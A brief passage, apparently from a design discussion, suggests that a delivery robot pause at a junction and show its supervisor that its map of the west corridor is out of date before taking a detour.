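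A pause at the junction would be simpler for the delivery robot. The robot could wait ten seconds and show the supervisor the best reason to doubt the detour, for example that nobody has updated its map of the west corridor since March. It would only need to know how old the map is, not that the steps are missing from it.
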